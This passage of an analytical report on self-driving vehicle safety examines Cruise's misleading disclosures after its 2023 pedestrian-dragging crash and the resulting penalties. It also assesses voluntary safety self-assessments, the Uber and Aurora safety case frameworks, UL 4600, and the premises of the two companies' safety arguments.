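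But this counts only against a coordinated plan, and there is considerable evidence that individuals saw a regulator's false impression and left it alone. At 12:13 p.m. on 3 October, just after the DMV meeting, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" that the taxi had moved, and called this a concern. Cruise's engineers presented a full analysis of the movement to managers around noon and to senior leaders at 12:40, but nobody then contacted the DMV to explain it. Other employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that somebody in the DMV meeting called Cruise lucky that officials didn't ask. Quinn Emanuel reasoned, correctly, that relief after a meeting does not prove an intent to deceive during it, but this has little bearing on the following ten days.

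The firm was also in an awkward position because its clients were Cruise, Cruise's holding company and a General Motors holding company. It interviewed no regulators, so where Cruise's staff and officials disagreed, as with the DMV and the CPUC, it weighed Cruise's interviews and documents against the agencies' written complaints. It could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after Cruise laid them off.

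The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', although General Motors had pushed for the corrected report. He thought Cruise behaved worst towards the press. He argued that, whatever happened with the agencies, Cruise misled the public and at some point did so intentionally. He found the firm's evidence for this compelling but its conclusion too soft. The internal messages support his view. Philip Koopman's advice to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light seems sound for their conclusions but less so for their facts, many of which are very damaging to the firm's own clients.

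In November 2024, Cruise admitted and accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with "intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Ten months earlier, Cruise had announced that it accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions, including that the evidence did not establish intent.

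The two positions are hard to reconcile, but not impossible. The prosecutors' charge concerned the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel's finding was mostly about the briefings. A company also has reasons to admit a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors did not publicly name anyone who had the intent. Their account of the facts largely matches Quinn Emanuel's, including the video that failed to play. Most likely, Cruise had no plan to conceal the dragging from every regulator, but several senior people knew officials had missed it and chose to say nothing.

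### The penalties and the end of the taxi service

| Date | Body | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty and new collision reports |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

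The payments come to $2,112,500, and the smallest involved the longest argument. In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should not be punished for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000. The judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 full days between Cruise's phone call and its written answer, when the commission lacked the full details. Cruise agreed to the higher sum, and the commission approved the settlement in June 2024, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024). Claims Journal described it as the maximum penalty available, although the judge had also raised the possibility of a different amount under other sections of the law.

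The agreement with NHTSA covered more of how Cruise ran its cars, requiring the company to report its mileage by zip code, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days. Cruise also had to disclose the measures it used to judge safety, including the results that would make it shrink its operations. Facts like these would let a regulator test a safety argument.

The Justice Department's agreement let Cruise avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms for three years. Cruise had to set up a safety compliance programme, report on it annually and cooperate with government investigations. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation and for no longer employing the people it had identified as responsible.

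By then most of the leadership had gone. Vogt left after the crash, as did the chief product officer and the head of communications. In December 2023 Cruise parted with nine more people, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams, and cut 24 percent of its workforce. It also created the post of chief safety officer.

Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. It moved the technical work to driver assistance for its own cars. General Motors did not blame the crash or the way Cruise had reported it, so how much they contributed to the decision is uncertain. But by then Cruise had gone more than 13 months without driverless operations, while its competitors kept operating. The decision came less than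 three months into the NHTSA agreement, so the agency had little chance to learn whether the extra reporting would have worked.

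## Did the companies' published safety reports match what they did?

Uber had never published a safety report when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. It published its first on 2 November that year. General Motors also published a report on its self-driving cars in 2018. Cruise published its own in November 2022, eleven months before one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

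A company can publish nothing, publish statements that its conduct contradicts, or publish statements so general that no conduct could contradict them. The last problem will be the hardest for readers to spot because every sentence is true.

### What the federal guidance asks for

Uber and General Motors published voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs). According to the NTSB, NHTSA planned in 2016 to ask developers for a safety assessment and said it might one day make this compulsory. NHTSA's 2017 guidance kept the assessment voluntary and did not ask companies to delay testing until they had published one.

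The guidance lists 12 safety elements. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, its 2025 justification of the scheme to the White House budget office, estimated how long a company would need to write up each element.

| Element | What it covers | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Design process, hazard analysis, backups, software testing | 30 |
| Operational design domain | Roads, places, speeds and weather | 25 |
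| Object and event detection and response | Noticing and reacting to other road users | 45 |
| Fallback | Reaching a minimal risk condition | 90 |
| Validation methods | Simulation, track tests and road tests | 90 |
| Human–machine interface | Communication with drivers, passengers and people outside | 25 |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protecting occupants and limiting harm to others | 25 |
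| Post-crash behaviour | What the car does after a collision | 25 |
| Data recording | Keeping enough data to reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | Teaching staff, dealers and customers the system's limits | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | Obeying traffic law, and when to depart from it | 85 |

The U.S. Department of Transportation suggested that companies state, for each element, either that they had considered it during development or that it did not apply. The department also hoped for concise information on methods, but told companies to leave out business secrets and not to recount everything they had done.

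The advice within each element is just as loose. Under human–machine interface, for example, the guidance encourages developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention would be "reasonable and appropriate". The NTSB called this a weak case for monitoring. Monitoring might have caught Vasquez watching her phone.

The department also strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into law, so a state that made the report a condition of testing would have gone against its advice.

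### How many companies published one?

By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted reports, while 62 held permits to test in California, so at most about a quarter of the permit holders had published one. The NTSB found that the reports varied considerably in detail and in the topics they covered. It blamed this on cursory guidance and a voluntary scheme in which nobody assessed the reports.

In October 2024 NHTSA counted 59 companies active in the United States, and 27 of them had published safety reports. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because NHTSA built its list partly from its own index of published reports and dropped companies that had stopped operating.

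NHTSA also wrote that it knew of no company that had fully updated its report, although two had added an appendix. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber filed an update in August 2020, which NHTSA may have counted as an appendix. Developers change their software constantly, so readers may learn little about the cars now on the road from a report that nobody has revised for several years.

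In August 2026 the federal index, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies. It also had a list of nine companies, including Uber, whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked. Bosch, one of the first 12 publishers that NHTSA had applauded in early 2019, was on neither list. Apple was still listed more than two years after giving up on its car. Tesla, which began a robotaxi service in 2025, was not listed.

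NHTSA staff read the reports but do not assess them. The agency expected four new reports a year and estimated that reading and posting them would cost the government $256.24 a year. It estimated that each company would spend about $70,600 on labour to produce a report.

### What Uber promised after the crash

Uber's report, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, was 70 pages long, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*. Its five principles were that the cars should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Kenner (2019), who directed product safety engineering at Uber's self-driving unit, told a workshop in June 2019 that the company was developing a safety case to show that it met these principles.

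Uber released the report alongside an outside review of its safety culture by the law firm LeClairRyan. The Eno Center for Transportation (2018), a think tank, noted that none of the five earlier VSSAs came with such a review and that only Ford's mentioned how to measure performance, just once.

In *Uber ATG Safety Report*, Koopman (2018) found Uber's report much more detailed than other companies' reports. He also pointed out that publishing anything put a company in the top 10 percent for transparency, because about 90 percent had published nothing. He considered Uber's new approach to road testing reasonable given practice at the time, but left open whether Uber could make its production vehicles safe enough.

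The NTSB's investigation makes it possible to check some of the commitments.

| Commitment or recommendation | What the NTSB recorded by late 2019 |
|---|---|
| Two trained "mission specialists" in each test car (Uber's report) | Two in each car from December 2018, after at least 30 hours of instruction and two tests |
| A safety management system, built with outside expertise (external review) | Work under way, led by someone who had set one up for a previous employer, with completion expected by 2024 |
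| Senior managers for operational safety and operator training (external review) | A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, in charge of both |

ITS International's *Uber seeks to resume AV trials nearly eight months after Arizona fatality* (2018) reported that Uber had promised two specialists, and this is the clearest case of Uber doing what it said. Its other changes also went well beyond paperwork. The NTSB concluded that Uber's plans and its new oversight of operators had begun to address the failings behind the crash.

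Still, this was an easy time for Uber to keep its word. Federal investigators were discussing Uber's shortcomings with the company, and some of their evidence was what it told them. Uber was also testing only on its one-mile loop, where a second person in each car cost little. It would have faced pressure to drop that person again as it expanded. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer, years before the safety management system was due to be finished.

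### Would an earlier report have helped?

If Uber had published a safety report before the Tempe crash, it probably would not have revealed the problems that led to the crash. In early 2018 the company could have written that its operators trained for at least three weeks and practised reacting to jaywalkers. It could also have written that it banned phones, that managers spot-checked camera footage, and that its policy required drug tests before hiring and at random afterwards.

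All of that would have accurately described Uber's policies. But Uber could not tell the NTSB how often managers had checked the footage, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. It had never tested Vasquez for drugs, even after the crash. Uber could truthfully have written "our policy requires random drug tests." Writing "we test our operators at random" would have been misleading, but few readers would have noticed the difference.

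Readers would have learned more from a number, such as how many hours of footage managers had watched in the previous month. The guidance does not call for such figures, so requiring Uber to file a report would have helped only if someone had read it critically and asked for the missing figures.

### General Motors and Cruise

The federal index lists General Motors but not Cruise. General Motors published its report years before Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco, while Cruise published its own in 2022, much closer to the crash. A comparison with four elements of the guidance shows that it would not have prompted either company to describe the weakness that mattered most on 2 October 2023.

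| Element | What the guidance suggests | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Consider a hazard analysis and risk assessment | Cruise had a severity scale and a set of responses to collisions, but had not allowed for the software misjudging where a person was |
| Fallback | Stop safely, preferably outside an active lane | The taxi tried to pull over with a woman underneath |
| Post-crash behaviour | Consider moving off the road, cutting power to the wheels, and sending data to an operations centre | The taxi sent video to remote staff but moved before they could act on it |
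| Data recording | Record enough to reconstruct the crash, and be able to share it with the authorities | The car recorded the dragging, but the California DMV did not get a copy of the full video until 13 October |

Cruise could have truthfully claimed to have considered all four elements. Its pullover rule even resembled one of the guidance's suggestions. Under the guidance, the right response does depend on the severity of the crash, and another of its suggestions, cutting power to the wheels, would have kept the car from dragging the woman. A careful engineer might have noticed that cutting power conflicts with moving off the road. But the post-crash element does not address how the car chooses between them, or how it knows where the person it hit is.

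After the crash, Cruise staff told reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately. Of the company's public statements, this was the one its own records most clearly contradicted. Its leaders later said they believed Cruise owed the media a different level of disclosure than it owed regulators. That attitude is a problem for voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs), which depend on companies choosing to inform the public.

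In November 2023, The Intercept reported that internal Cruise documents had raised concerns about whether its cars recognised children reliably and took enough extra care around them. A useful safety report would have covered these concerns. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and had its lowest tolerance for risk around them. In that reply, Cruise did not say how often the software failed to recognise a child, or how the cars behaved when that happened.

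The New York Times reported that remote staff had to assist Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, responded that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time on average. The two figures are compatible. At an average of 10 mph, which is plausible for a city taxi, a car covers 2.5 to 5 miles in 15 to 30 minutes. If remote staff were helping for 2 to 4 percent of that time, each session lasted about 20 to 70 seconds.

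A car that asks for advice while stopped may be safer than one that guesses, so frequent help is not necessarily dangerous. But the figure would have mattered to anyone judging how much the service depended on staff and a working phone network. The guidance's human–machine interface element says only that any remote dispatcher should be able to know the system's status at all times.

### The case for reports that nobody approves

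NHTSA's defence is that voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs) were never meant to assure safety. In its 2025 submission, the agency wrote that their purpose is to show the public and the states that developers are considering safety, to promote transparency, and to strengthen confidence. A short public document that leaves out trade secrets is poorly suited to proving that a car is safe. Federal approval might do harm if NHTSA had no good test of what was adequate, because the public would trust the approval. The NTSB accepted that a standard measure of how well a system perceives the road would be hard to devise.

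This is a reasonable defence of a modest scheme, but in the same submission NHTSA makes a larger claim for it, calling VSSAs a mechanism through which companies "can demonstrate the safety" of their systems. NHTSA adds that states which require permission for testing review the reports before issuing a permit. A state that relies on a report NHTSA has not assessed has to check it itself, and the NTSB complained that states had no effective federal tool for doing so.

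When NHTSA sought comments in October 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, repeated the board's call for NHTSA to require safety reports and evaluate them, writing that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient." The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made the narrower request that each company say how and where it would publish data on its crashes and how much its cars drive, so that outsiders could test its claims.

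The institute's proposal would cost little and would not require NHTSA to approve anything. It would not have revealed Uber's unwatched footage, since crash counts would not show it, but it would have given readers something to compare with the companies' assurances. The NTSB's proposal might have revealed the footage if NHTSA had reviewers who knew what to ask and had time to ask it.

NHTSA turned down both, saying that any change would mean revising the 2017 guidance and that no revision was under way. That reason no longer holds, because NHTSA is now preparing new guidance and, according to Holland & Knight (2026), the Transportation Department's national strategy of September 2026 supersedes its policy statements on automated vehicles back to 2016. The strategy creates no binding obligations. The current approval to collect VSSAs runs until 30 April 2028.

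The safety cases that the SELF DRIVE Act would require may share one weakness of the voluntary reports. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, complained at a hearing on the draft that it did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. A safety case would give NHTSA far more to examine than a VSSA does, but the agency would have to ask for it.

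## What did Uber and Aurora publish as safety cases after 2018, and what do they show?

Uber published the outline of a safety case on 16 July 2019, sixteen months after the Tempe crash. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, published its own outline in August 2021 and relied on it in 2025 to run trucks in Texas without a driver. Both companies published their claims but almost none of the evidence for them.

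Uber and Aurora each published a Safety Case Framework, which lists the claims a developer thinks it has to prove. A framework becomes a safety case only when the developer picks the claims that apply to a particular vehicle and use, and attaches evidence to each. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* explains this difference and says that some risk will remain after all the work is done.

### Uber's tree of claims

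Uber drew its framework in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that safety engineers have used since the 1990s. Each claim goes in a box called a goal. Lines connect it to the smaller claims that support it, and connect the lowest claims to circles that represent evidence. Other shapes contain strategies, which explain why the smaller claims together are enough, and contexts, which state the conditions in which a claim is meant to hold.

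Uber's top claim was that its "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", according to Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars*. The five branches below it matched the five principles in Uber's 2018 safety report, and Aurora kept all five. Aurora words them as follows in its public version, shown with the number of claims that Aurora (2024) counted under each in a slide presentation.

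| Branch | Claim | Claims in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every safety issue it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
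| Trustworthy | The organisation running the vehicles is trustworthy | 40 |

This structure's greatest strength is its breadth. Much of what the NTSB criticised at Uber, such as unmonitored operators and a poor safety culture, had nothing to do with how the software worked, so a purely technical argument would have left it out.

### One branch, followed down

The framework got a mixed reception on a mailing list for safety engineers. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, complained that Uber had published its goals without coming close to hard questions such as "how safe is safe enough?" He wanted the company to develop one difficult goal, perhaps cybersecurity, in enough detail to show how it would meet that goal. Hunter (2019) replied that the published goals were only the first layers and that it was good Uber had made them public,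 although he found the strategy and context missing.

Hunter quoted enough of the cybersecurity goals to try what Thomas asked for. Under the resilient branch, goal G4.3 was "Potential harm from cyber intrusion is appropriately mitigated." Two levels down, G4.3.4.2 was "Over the air updates minimise duration of cyber vulnerabilities."

To support that smaller claim, Uber would have needed to record when it learned of each weakness and when the last car received the fix. It would also have needed a time limit, because "minimise" could mean a day or three months, and a rule for cars that missed it, such as keeping them in the depot.

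Hunter also noticed that a software update can endanger a car as much as an intrusion can. Elsewhere in the tree, Uber would have had to claim that it thoroughly tests every new version of the software before installing it. The faster it sends out a security fix, the less time it has for those tests. Both claims are sensible, but the tension between them is easy to miss in a diagram whose lines mostly run up and down.

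### From Uber to Aurora

In August 2020 Uber set up an independent Safety and Responsibility Advisory Board and promised to open the framework to peer review, Claims Journal (2020) reported. After the sale to Aurora, Nat Beuse, a former NHTSA official who had been Uber's head of safety, became Aurora's chief safety officer, so it is unsurprising that the framework's top claim and branches survived almost unchanged.

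Aurora widened the framework to cover heavy trucks as well as cars, and planned from the start to derive several safety cases from it. *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (Lieu, 2021) showed three, for road driving with a safety operator, track driving without one, and road driving without one.

Aurora seems to have published less of its safety case tree than Uber did. Uber had put its framework into the public domain, while Aurora released the top four levels. If the top claim counts as the first level, the goal about software updates is on the fifth.

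### Driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* came out in March 2025, shortly before the launch. By then the company had completed several safety cases for trucks with an operator on board. Those cases included claims about hiring and training operators and about whether a person could control the truck. The case for driving between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board was "on the verge of closing".

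Aurora closes a claim when the requirement behind it passes its tests. If the requirement fails, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have its Safety Review Board of senior leaders accept it. Aurora would not launch until the case was complete and the board had signed off. The process is respectable, but readers cannot tell how many claims closed because a test passed and how many because the board accepted a risk.

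Aurora did publish some evidence from re-creating fatal crashes in simulation. It looked at fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022 and found 29 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. It concluded that the system would have prevented all 29.

Aurora's 29 successes out of 29 are a good result, and they probably reflect real advantages, since a computer does not fall asleep. But they are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Aurora also ran the simulations itself, using whatever data existed about each crash. And because humans caused those crashes, replaying them would not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as Uber's one-second delay.

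By the start of May 2025, Aurora was hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks PACCAR, which builds the trucks, asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. This observer was not meant to drive. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, agreed to the request but wrote that the evidence in the safety case showed the truck did not need anyone there.

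In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks, built on a vehicle from a different manufacturer, International. The new hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Roush, the engineering company producing the trucks, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). In August, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the state's new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By October, some of the autonomous trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing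 Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*).

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. That is too few miles to judge their death rate with much confidence, since even a vehicle a hundred times as dangerous as average would probably cover that distance without killing anyone. For now, the claim that the trucks are safe depends mostly on the safety case.

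### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a standard for safety cases for autonomous products, came out in 2020. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety organisation, developed it with Philip Koopman, then at the consultancy Edge Case Research. A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of comments, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The panel included members from Uber, Aurora, the U.S. Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety.

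A developer that follows the standard has to write a safety case covering the product's whole life, including maintenance and misuse. It also has to work through long lists of hazards and pitfalls, which Koopman calls "Did you think of that?" lists, and give a reason for any item it decides does not apply. These lists improve on the frameworks because, without them, a company can draw a tree of claims that covers only the dangers it already has in mind.

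Underwriters Laboratories says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for performance and no acceptable level of risk, so two developers could both conform to it while accepting very different risks. The standard also does not cover road testing, so it would not have applied to Uber's test drives in Tempe even if it had existed in 2018.

The standard also requires developers to keep checking their argument after the vehicles are on the road, using safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold that should prompt the developer to investigate. In a presentation, Edge Case Research (2020) said indicators are for checking whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

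Checking assumptions is the most valuable of these. Uber's software in effect assumed that pedestrians cross only near crosswalks. Operators routinely met people crossing elsewhere, so counting them would have shown the assumption to be false almost immediately. A developer can check an assumption this way only if it has written it down. Another contributor to the same mailing-list discussion argued that announcements like Uber's "have little meaning" without an explicit statement of the environment a car is designed for.

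Aurora gives hard braking as its example of an indicator. It explains that a single hard stop may be the right response, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed. If a hypothetical fleet drives 10,000 miles a week and brakes hard about 10 times, chance alone would produce a week with 20 or more hard stops only about once in 300 weeks. A type of collision that happens once in a million miles would occur in this fleet about once in two years, which is too late for a warning. Indicators therefore have to measure things that happen often and tend to come before a crash.

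The rate of hard braking can also be a misleading indicator. Uber's car would have scored well on it because Uber had designed the car to avoid braking hard. To catch that, Uber would also have needed to count the times the software held back from braking and the hazard turned out to be real. Comparing the rate with past rates shows only whether braking has got worse, so it would reveal little about a fleet like Cruise's if the rate had been too high all along.

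### Outside reviews

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as the developer's own audit, but the assessor can work for the same company if they are separate enough from the people who built the product. In its 2025 report, Aurora mentions only an internal assessment of how well it conforms to various voluntary standards. The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Aurora's safety policies and programmes in 2024 (Aurora), but that audit checked how the company works more than whether its safety argument is right.

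Aurora hired Edge Case (formerly Edge Case Research) to review its safety case in early 2026, when its trucks had been in commercial service for most of a year. Over three months, the reviewers examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that they chose themselves. They called the case well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained.

This is much better than no review, and the reviewers had broad access to Aurora's staff and systems, but a sample can still miss a lot. In a hypothetical case where 5 of 460 claims have weak evidence, a reviewer who checked 46 at random would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Good reviewers would do better by concentrating on the riskiest claims. Edge Case's announcement did not include the number of claims it had sampled or any problems it found.

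Urmson also sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said he has no part in choosing projects or influencing the content of its reports. Still, a company paid to review its own director's firm is less independent than people expect an accident investigator to be. The field is small, so some overlap is hard to avoid. It is also young, and *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), a paper published by SAE International, noted that systematic ways of evaluating these safety cases "remain underdeveloped".

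Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published less about its list of claims and more about how it judges them. Its *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) describes a method that assesses the credibility of the arguments and of the evidence, then checks whether staff have applied the method properly. *Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, explains how to judge the support for each claim from the bottom up. This comes closer to addressing Thomas's question about what evidence would be sufficient, although outsiders can see only the method and not the results. TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's programme, and Waymo's *Independent audits* (2025) reports that the programme met an international standard and the AVSC's best practice for assessing safety cases. The audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, and the company did not present it as a judgement of the cars themselves.

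### Would the frameworks have caught the two faults?

Aurora organized its 2025 report around the framework, so readers can see roughly where the failures in Tempe and San Francisco would fit.

| What went wrong | Branch |
|---|---|
| Uber's software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Proficient |
| Uber's car waited a second before emergency braking | Proficient |
| It would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash | Resilient |
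| Uber rarely checked that operators were watching the road | Trustworthy |
| Cruise's map showed the edge of the lane incorrectly | Proficient |
| Cruise's taxi set off again after hitting a person | Resilient |

A claim that the vehicle brakes when a collision is likely would go under "proficient", where Aurora lists collision avoidance among the skills its system must have. Uber would have had to write such a claim and find evidence for it. But its engineers already knew about the braking delay, because they had designed it. They could have supported the claim with tests in which the car recognised a hazard early, and relied on the operator for the rest. The claims about operators, on a different branch, would have cited Uber's written policies, so every claim would have had some evidence.

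The danger becomes obvious only when someone considers the branches together and asks how much time the operator has once the car starts delaying its response. Alvery asked a similar question in 2019 in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*: did anything in Uber's document ensure that a normal person could do what it expected of a driver? That question belongs under Aurora's claims about whether an operator can control the truck. Somebody would still have had to test this with the delay switched on, so the structure would have made discovering the danger more likely, but not certain.

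The claim that the vehicle behaves safely after a collision, which falls under "resilient", would have been more useful in the Cruise crash. Aurora commits that after an impact the truck will detect the collision, carry out a post-collision behaviour and alert remote assistance. Once it has stopped completely, it will immobilise itself so that it cannot endanger bystanders or the people involved. Cruise's taxi stopped completely before it drove off, so a rule like Aurora's would almost certainly have prevented the dragging.

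Two gaps remain in what Aurora has published. It does not explain whether the post-collision behaviour can include driving to the shoulder before that first stop, which could drag someone a long way. The commitment also depends on the truck detecting the collision. A fully loaded 36-tonne truck that hits a 70 kg person slows by about 0.2 percent, or 0.13 mph at 65 mph, whereas a 1.7-tonne car would slow by about 4 percent. The truck would therefore have to rely on its sensors to detect the person, which is what failed in San Francisco. Aurora does stage encounters with people lying in the road on its test tracks, because its trucks had never encountered one lying in their lane in public traffic. These tests should help the truck detect someone ahead of it, but it is less clear that they would help with someone already underneath.

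Cruise could probably have filled in this part of a framework too, by describing its collision detection subsystem. Whether a safety case would expose that subsystem's mistake about the woman's position depends on evidence several levels more detailed than anything Uber or Aurora published.

### Claims in public, evidence in private

One of Lieu's slides for Aurora read, "An argument without evidence is baseless". Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) reported that Aurora was arguing for sharing its claims together with detailed evidence for each. That month, Aurora released only the upper part of its tree of claims. It said in its announcement that it was still developing the evidence internally, and that this might consist of test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments.

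There are decent reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Detailed results on cybersecurity would help attackers, results on sensors would help competitors, and the full evidence would be too long for most people to read. But Aurora could publish its rate of hard braking, and the threshold at which it investigates, without revealing how its software works. It could also take one claim that matters to other road users, such as the one about collisions with pedestrians, and publish all the evidence for it. Thomas asked Uber for much the same in 2019.

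Uber mainly defended its framework as a starting point for others. Noah Zych, chief of staff of its self-driving unit, conceded that it was imperfect, and Beuse called it "an entire industry approach". The industry has since partly moved towards a common approach. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a shared public template that follows UL 4600, and the 2026 SAE paper uses it as a benchmark for assessing other companies' arguments.

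Headings are easy to share, however. Aurora describes its hardest problem as situations that its engineers have not thought of and that the system cannot handle. Its example is a developer that has never considered trucks carrying windmill blades. Another company may already know about such a hazard, so a shared list of near misses and failed tests would probably be more useful than another diagram.

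Aurora believed that its safety case was complete, but PACCAR, which built the truck, still wanted an observer in the seat. PACCAR may have been overcautious, or it may have known something about its prototype parts that Aurora had underrated. The evidence that could settle this would fall under the safety case's claims about the base vehicle, and nobody outside the two companies could see it.

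## What is special about arguing that a learned driver is safe?

Neither Uber nor Cruise had published a full safety argument before one of its cars hit a pedestrian, but each company's design choices and procedures imply one. Writing out the premises of both arguments shows where the reasoning failed and how much of the failure came from machine learning.

### The premises Uber relied on

Uber was testing with one operator in each car. Its reasoning must have run roughly like this:

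1. The software handles most situations on its mapped routes. (True, going by the crash record.)
2. An attentive operator can catch the remaining mistakes in time. (Probably true in Tempe, where the NTSB estimated that such a person would have had 2 to 4 seconds.)
3. The operator is attentive. (False.)
4. When the software detects an emergency late, waiting a second is safer than risking a false positive. (False in Tempe, where nobody was ready to act during that second.)

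Therefore, testing on public roads is acceptably safe.

The safety argument depended mostly on the claim that operators were attentive. In an invented example, the software makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and a watchful operator catches 99 out of 100, so the public faces one uncaught mistake every million miles. Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down. If operators like her missed every mistake made while they looked down, the public would face one uncaught mistake about every 29,000 miles.

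The claim that the software handled "most situations" should also have come with a list of the ones it did not. Operators occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, so at least one gap was already known. With a list, Uber could have asked whether a single operator could cover each gap.

### The premises Cruise relied on

Cruise's taxis had no operator, so its argument for pulling over after a collision depended entirely on the car:

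1. After a collision, the taxi knows what it has hit and where. (Half true. It assumed it had hit a person, but placed her beside the car instead of in front.)
2. Clearing the lane lowers the risk. (True after most collisions, but false with someone under the car.)
3. Designers can set aside very rare sequences. (False.)

Therefore, the taxi may pull over after a side impact without waiting for anyone.

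The rule about clearing the lane was only as reliable as the estimate of where the person was. According to the Exponent analysis that Cruise released, the collision subsystem classified every impact as front, rear, left or right. The public version mentions no category for impacts the subsystem could not locate. If there had been one, Cruise could have linked it to an emergency stop.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) discusses Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of adding "defeaters" to a safety case. A defeater is a specific reason that a claim might be wrong, and the developer has to answer it or accept it as a remaining doubt. The obvious defeater for Cruise's first premise is that the lidar cannot see a person lying against the bumper. An equally obvious defeater for Uber's third premise is that the company had already caught 18 operators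 using their phones.

### When nothing is broken

Investigators found no fault in either automated driving system that could explain its crash, so both cars would have passed a safety analysis limited to faults.

Carmakers' main safety standard, ISO 26262, is about faults. It covers random hardware failures and systematic faults, such as software bugs, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge. Engineers who follow the standard ask what happens if a sensor fails, a wire breaks or a program crashes, and add backups or safe ways to stop. Uber's practice of discarding an object's earlier positions was a mistake, but the software was working as designed.

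Cruise's taxis monitored themselves in a similar way. They had five "degraded states", ranging from a minor malfunction that could wait until the end of the day to a total loss of the main driving system. All five described malfunctions or lost driving functions, so none covered a car in perfect working order that had lost track of a person whose position it had been following for half a minute. The taxi in the crash entered a degraded state only after it had started dragging the pedestrian.

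The companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the risk that remains when the system works as designed. This risk can come from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what the car perceives, in how it makes decisions, or in the specification itself. Engineers look for the triggering conditions that turn a limit into a hazard, then improve the system or restrict where it drives. They classify scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown, and try to reduce both known and unknown hazards.

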